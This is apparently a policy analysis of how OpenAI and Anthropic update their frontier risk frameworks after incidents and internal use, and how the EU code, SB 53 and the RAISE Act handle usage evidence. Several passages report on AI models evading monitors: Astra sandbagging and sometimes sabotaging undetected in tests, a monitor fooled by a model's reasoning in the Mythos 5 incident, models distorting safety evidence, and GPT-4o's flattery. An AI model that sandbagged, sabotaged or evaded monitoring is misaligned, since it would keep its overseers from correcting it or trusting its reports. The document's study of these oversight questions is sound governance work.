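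But a category as broad as misalignment can cover almost any surprising behaviour, so a company that classifies incidents this way may never need to change its list of risks, no matter how much it learns. For a broad category, it is more useful to ask whether the incidents changed the assessment of risk within it. Here they did, and Anthropic says they also changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failures can be.

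### Astra and the revision OpenAI expected to make

OpenAI's Astra model received its Critical rating through tests in a category the company already tracked, and the model was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. On 7 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the company had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

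OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI delayed the model and restricted access to it because of evidence that arrived before release. That evidence came mostly from tests designed to measure hacking ability, and OpenAI could act on it without changing its list of risks.

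OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that using Astra internally shaped the safeguards for the public version, including a monitoring system modelled on the internal one. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI has since made internal use a more formal part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use as a separate stage between research and public release, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal use as one way the company measures alignment.

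In version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached that level while version 2 was apparently still in force.

OpenAI had said it expected to make a revision but hadn't firmly promised one. The missing revision matters because version 2 contains no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. For cybersecurity, its guideline is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet such a standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls.

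OpenAI can argue that it specified the necessary safeguards over those weeks, and it described many of them publicly. It concluded that they reduced the risk enough to release Astra, but it made that judgment while developing the safeguards and under commercial pressure to release the model. If it had published a Critical standard in, say, March, outsiders could have checked Astra against requirements written before anyone knew which model would have to meet them.

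### Automated research, where internal use is the measure

For automated AI research, a developer's own use of its models is the most relevant real-world evidence. It can show how much the models speed up the work of building better ones, and most of that work happens inside AI companies.

OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement include effects that could appear in internal use before release. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It can reach Critical by either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is a research agent with superhuman ability. The "lagging indicator" is an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A company that waited for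 the lagging indicator would already have gone through months of very rapid progress.

Anthropic avoids part of this delay because its test for doubled progress counts doublings it expects as well as those it observes, if automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. It compares the pace of progress with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed significantly to research.

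Anthropic increasingly needs evidence from its own work because its tests are becoming less able to distinguish newer models from older ones. In August it said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. When an older and a newer model both complete every task in a test, the scores can't show how much better the newer one is. Records of how quickly real research is moving may still show a difference.

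On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with research. In a separate review, METR said the August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

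METR's estimate closely resembles Anthropic's test, but they measure different things. Models may improve faster on well-specified tasks than on the rest of a researcher's job, because such tasks have clear goals and answers that are easy to check. METR's figure would then overstate overall progress. But AI may already have been helping with research during METR's comparison period, in which case progress would have more than doubled compared with a period without such help.

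Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Internal evidence may well have informed the forecast, but Anthropic did not say that METR's findings led to the decision.

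Relying on expectations about future models lets a company prepare before the danger arrives. It also gives the company more discretion, because reasonable people can draw different conclusions about next year's models from the same internal records. Outsiders had little chance to judge for themselves, since Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers speed up their work, which is a plausible reason to keep evidence about this particular risk secret.

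Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop Anthropic from developing or releasing a model. At this level, it plans to collect records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, such as a model behaving suspiciously or an employee tampering with training. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically and to have at least one independent expert review its findings.

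In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a more direct restriction on internal use. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work that makes later models more powerful. The wait gives staff time to find problems before the model helps build its successor.

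A two-week wait would have been long enough to notice a problem as obvious as the flattery in GPT-4o, which OpenAI identified in three days. It would have been far too short to catch the January case involving Opus 4.6, unless Anthropic had been searching the right transcripts. The value of the wait therefore depends on how the company uses it. Staff may learn very little if they give the model little other work and search its transcripts only for familiar problems.

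### What employees can't reveal, and the risks of internal use

Employees use a model much less than the public does, so they are less likely to encounter its rare failures. A sample of 54,000 tasks, the size of OpenAI's simulation, has about a 5 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million tasks.

Even a larger staff at an AI company wouldn't resemble the public. Employees mostly ask models to write code, analyse data and run experiments. Their work can show a lot about whether an agent respects its permissions or speeds up research. Like early access for trusted partners, it shows little about what criminals will ask for or how a model affects vulnerable people. Internal use is therefore good evidence for two or three existing risk categories, but a poor way to discover harms that depend on who the user is.

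Internal use can also be more dangerous than public use, because a model inside an AI company may be able to influence how its successors are trained and distort the evidence about whether they are safe. In its industry recommendations, Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, so assessors will have to consider whether a model has manipulated key evidence.

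Monitoring is an imperfect defence against this. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to accept that the environment was simulated. Both companies found that their newer models behaved better in tests than earlier ones, but a clean record of internal use is less reassuring if a model can sometimes avoid detection.

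Release gates don't apply to a model that a company never releases, so Anthropic's staff can use Model 2 heavily without the company having to decide whether it is safe for the public. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and then restricts access for a period. Anthropic's 14-day wait also applies before a model's public release. Neither measure appears in the company's published safety framework, so either company could drop its measure without revising the framework.

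## Whether the law makes developers feed usage evidence into their risk lists

Developers can drop a voluntary measure when they like, so a legal duty might more dependably get usage evidence into their risk lists. The European Union comes closest to imposing one. Developers that follow its code of practice must consider evidence from use when they decide which risks a model poses, and that evidence can lead them to add a risk to their lists. California and New York require reports of certain incidents but don't require developers to reconsider their lists afterwards.

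### How the EU code builds a risk list

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties, according to a statement by its chairs reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

The safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, splits the list of risks into a fixed part and an open part. The fixed part has four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must always assess:

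- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

For the open part, the developer lists other risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. When compiling this list, it must take into account what it has learned from monitoring after release, serious incidents and near misses, including evidence about similar models. It then decides which of the listed risks are "systemic".

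If a risk qualifies, the developer has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and explain in its framework how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must not release the model until it has judged the risk acceptable, so usage evidence can lead to a new risk category that can block a release. The developer would normally define the category by measurable levels of capability, but for a risk outside the fixed four it can use other criteria if capability levels are unsuitable. Other criteria would help with emotional reliance, because a more capable model may well be safer.

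However, the definition of a systemic risk excludes many harms. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. Speed and irreversibility count in favour of including a risk, but neither is essential, whereas OpenAI's own criteria require a harm to be immediate or irremediable.

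Two harms discussed earlier, harm to public mental health and non-consensual intimate images, are good tests of the open part. Samwald and colleagues tell developers to draw on a list of examples that includes both. OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis seven months before it issued its legal framework in May 2026. Grok's users produced sexualised images of real people about six months before xAI revised its framework in June 2026. Neither company created a category for the harm in its public framework.

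Both may have considered the harm and rejected it. Much weaker models can also flatter a vulnerable person or produce a fake nude, so a developer could argue that these harms aren't specific to the most advanced capabilities. That reading of the definition is plausible, but the AI Act also refers to a model's reach, and ChatGPT's reach is a large part of the concern about mental health.

Developers must report to the EU's AI Office how they identified their risks, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A fuller public account would be useful. In *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Future of Life Institute found that Google's framework, for example, attributed its choice of risks to "early research" without describing a formal method.

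### Monitoring and incidents under the code

The code suggests many ways to monitor a released model, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searches of social media and known malware. Developers can choose among them. The monitoring is mainly meant to check whether risks already on the list are still acceptable, but developers must also use the results for the open part of the list.

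In July 2026 the AI Office showed developers how analysing real-world use could contribute to their risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

Developers must report serious incidents within set deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The deadline runs from when the developer learns its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. If a family showed a company on 3 March that its chatbot had probably contributed to their son's suicide, the company would have to report the death by 13 March, long before any lawsuit reached court.

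Developers must also investigate the causes of serious incidents to inform their risk assessments. They must reassess the whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate, such as a serious incident or near miss that probably shows a risk to be unacceptable. Incidents involving similar models count, so the Hugging Face breach could be a reason for one of OpenAI's rivals to review its own framework.

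Near misses matter most for the rare warnings that developers might otherwise ignore. In the imaginary case of power-trading agents that all withdrew their offers at once, nobody lost electricity, so there may have been no serious incident to report. The developer would still have to consider the event as a near miss the next time it compiled its risk list, but it could decide that the risk wasn't systemic.

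Each time a developer updates its framework, it must record how and why it changed the document and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Office may therefore be able to see links that the public can't between usage evidence and a new risk category.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

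To count as catastrophic, a single incident must exceed the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the model must have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
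- by evading the control of its developer or user

Usage evidence can show that one of these risks is more foreseeable than a developer had thought, but it can't add a fourth risk. If a chatbot gravely injured 2,000 people one at a time, the injuries would not count as a catastrophe, because no single incident injured more than 50 people. A billion-dollar extortion campaign might also fall outside the definition if a criminal directed the model, since the model would have had human oversight.

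A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, update it "as appropriate", and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework must also describe any criteria that trigger an update. The law doesn't require a developer to promise to review its risk list after a new pattern of misuse, but a developer that included this promise in its framework would be legally bound to keep it.

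The reporting rules are also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A developer may not have to report that a model escaped a test and broke into another company's systems if nobody was hurt and the damage was modest.

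New York copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text of the state's RAISE Act, which has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same yearly review. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the required frameworks as identical. The main difference in incident reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York.

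| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks a developer must cover | Four fixed risks, plus others it identifies | Three ways of causing a catastrophe | Same three |
| Evidence from use when listing risks | Must consider it | No requirement | No requirement |
| Framework review | Every 12 months, or sooner after some incidents and near misses | At least yearly | At least yearly |
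| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |

Incident reports could eventually lead to changes in the laws. From 2028, New York's new oversight office will publish a yearly report on incidents, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the act. California's process is weaker. Its Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but "catastrophic risk" isn't one of them. The state's emergency services office will publish a separate summary of incidents but has no explicit duty to recommend changes.

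### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to serve both as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The document covers exactly the four risks the code requires. OpenAI took its definitions of cyber and weapons risks almost word for word from the code, and its definition of loss of control combines the code's wording with California's list of crimes.

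Harmful manipulation and loss of control therefore appear in this document because of the legal lists. OpenAI had dropped persuasion a year earlier because it didn't fit the company's own criteria, and California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so the EU code is by far the best explanation for manipulation's return. Under the two-part test, this is a change to a list with a stated cause, but the cause is law rather than evidence from real-world use.

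Usage evidence may have influenced how OpenAI described the risk. The code covers manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, while OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. These resemble the cases OpenAI's investigators had been finding since 2024. But they are also the most obvious examples of political manipulation, and the company doesn't attribute the wording to its investigations.

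The document defines three tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model does sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. But they add to the Preparedness Framework, which has no thresholds for sandbagging or undermining safeguards and leaves both on its research list.

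The consequences of reaching a tier are less definite than those for a tracked category. In the legal document, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't say which safeguards each tier requires or when they must be in place. It makes a broad judgment from all the available evidence.

OpenAI has published no tiers for harmful manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but is still developing a way to assess manipulation. This appears to conflict with the code, which lets a developer omit measurable tiers only for risks outside the fixed four. The full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain tiers for manipulation, but the public document sets no level of manipulative ability at which OpenAI would have to hold back a model.

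### What happens to an incident at OpenAI

OpenAI's legal framework describes fairly completely how the company handles incidents, except for how one might change its risk list. The company may learn of a problem through automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators or the press. Its response teams then look for the root cause and try to fix it, and OpenAI may carry out a retrospective to record the lessons.

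OpenAI also uses monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents when it *analyses* a risk. But when it describes how it *identifies* risks, it mentions internal research and "signals", outside experts, industry bodies, governments and legal requirements. "Signals" could include evidence from use, but the EU code requires developers to consider such evidence explicitly when identifying risks, so OpenAI's public description is vaguer than the rule it is meant to implement.

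The rules for revising the document leave a similar gap. OpenAI reassesses it at least every 12 months, considering factors such as changes in the law, new model capabilities and "other incidents affecting the industry". This list doesn't specifically mention incidents involving OpenAI's own models, although OpenAI says a serious incident could lead it to update its report on a particular model.

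The people who can propose a change include the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days. A misuse investigator who wanted a new category would need one of the listed people to propose it, and the proposal would then go through a process designed mainly to keep the company within the law.

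### Anthropic's separate documents

Anthropic keeps its legal duties out of its Responsible Scaling Policy because, it says, it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It says it will address any further legal requirements in separate documents. It also declines to use any statutory definition of catastrophic risk in the policy.

Anthropic published the main separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic listed cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control in its announcement, and added harmful manipulation in a later description of the same framework. It may have left manipulation out of the announcement, but if it added the risk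 later, the EU code is again the most likely reason.

OpenAI also has separate voluntary and legal documents, but they are more closely connected than Anthropic's. OpenAI describes the legal one as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, and its highest cyber and biological tiers largely repeat the framework's Critical thresholds. If OpenAI redefined one of those thresholds because of evidence from use, it would have an obvious reason to update both documents. Anthropic could revise the cyber tiers in its legal document after a wave of attacks without changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no cyber threshold.

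Keeping the compliance document separate from the voluntary policy stops a legal minimum from determining what a company considers most dangerous, and it lets the company experiment with the voluntary policy. But it also makes that policy less likely to reflect new evidence of ordinary misuse, because the company can address that evidence in the compliance document and leave its main risk list unchanged.

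California's law may strengthen the incentive to keep risk lists short. A developer that breaks the safety framework it adopts under the law can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it adds a risk that the law doesn't require, it adds promises that the state might enforce. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer adding an internal test to adding a risk category. The penalty is small for the largest developers, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could harm it much more.

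### Whether legislators used evidence from use

Legislators seem to have relied mostly on forecasts, as developers did when they wrote their first frameworks. In its findings, the California Legislature expresses concern that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. It cites an expert report and testimony from hearings, but no incidents. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the bill as an attempt to turn that report's recommendations into law. Some of the experts and witnesses may have had real incidents in mind, so usage evidence could have influenced the bill indirectly.

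New York's findings express the same general concern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and that the amendments addressed this by following California. Samwald and colleagues based the EU's four fixed risks on the AI Act's definitions and on international approaches. They also invoke the precautionary principle and ask developers to extrapolate from adoption and research trends where data are lacking.

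The dates also limit how much the best-known misuse cases could have influenced these rules. The EU published the final code in July 2025, before Anthropic disclosed the extortion campaign run with Claude Code. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, about a month after that disclosure and before Anthropic revealed the espionage campaign in November.

California's legislators did rely on one kind of experience, developers' use of voluntary frameworks. They describe these frameworks as an industry best practice and complain that not every company reports consistently. The influence is therefore partly circular, because developers listed risks they expected, legislators adopted similar lists, and developers then wrote new documents to match the law.

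The law has done more than usage evidence to add categories to developers' risk lists. OpenAI wrote a new list to meet legal requirements, and xAI and Microsoft added risks from the EU code to their main frameworks. No developer has publicly cited usage evidence as its reason for adding a category. But the law hasn't clearly changed OpenAI's or Anthropic's main voluntary lists, and a company can list a risk without publishing a threshold for it, as OpenAI has done with manipulation.

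### Enforcement powers

The European Commission has had serious powers to enforce the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary.

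Morrison Foerster notes that New York's oversight office will be able to impose further reporting or publication requirements. The office could use that power to make developers explain how evidence from released models affected their risk lists. Neither state's law requires this explanation now.

In the EU, developers that follow the code must already consider usage evidence. The Commission could test how much this duty matters in practice by asking OpenAI how it considered its own data on users in crisis when it drew up its risk list, and why it left out public mental health.
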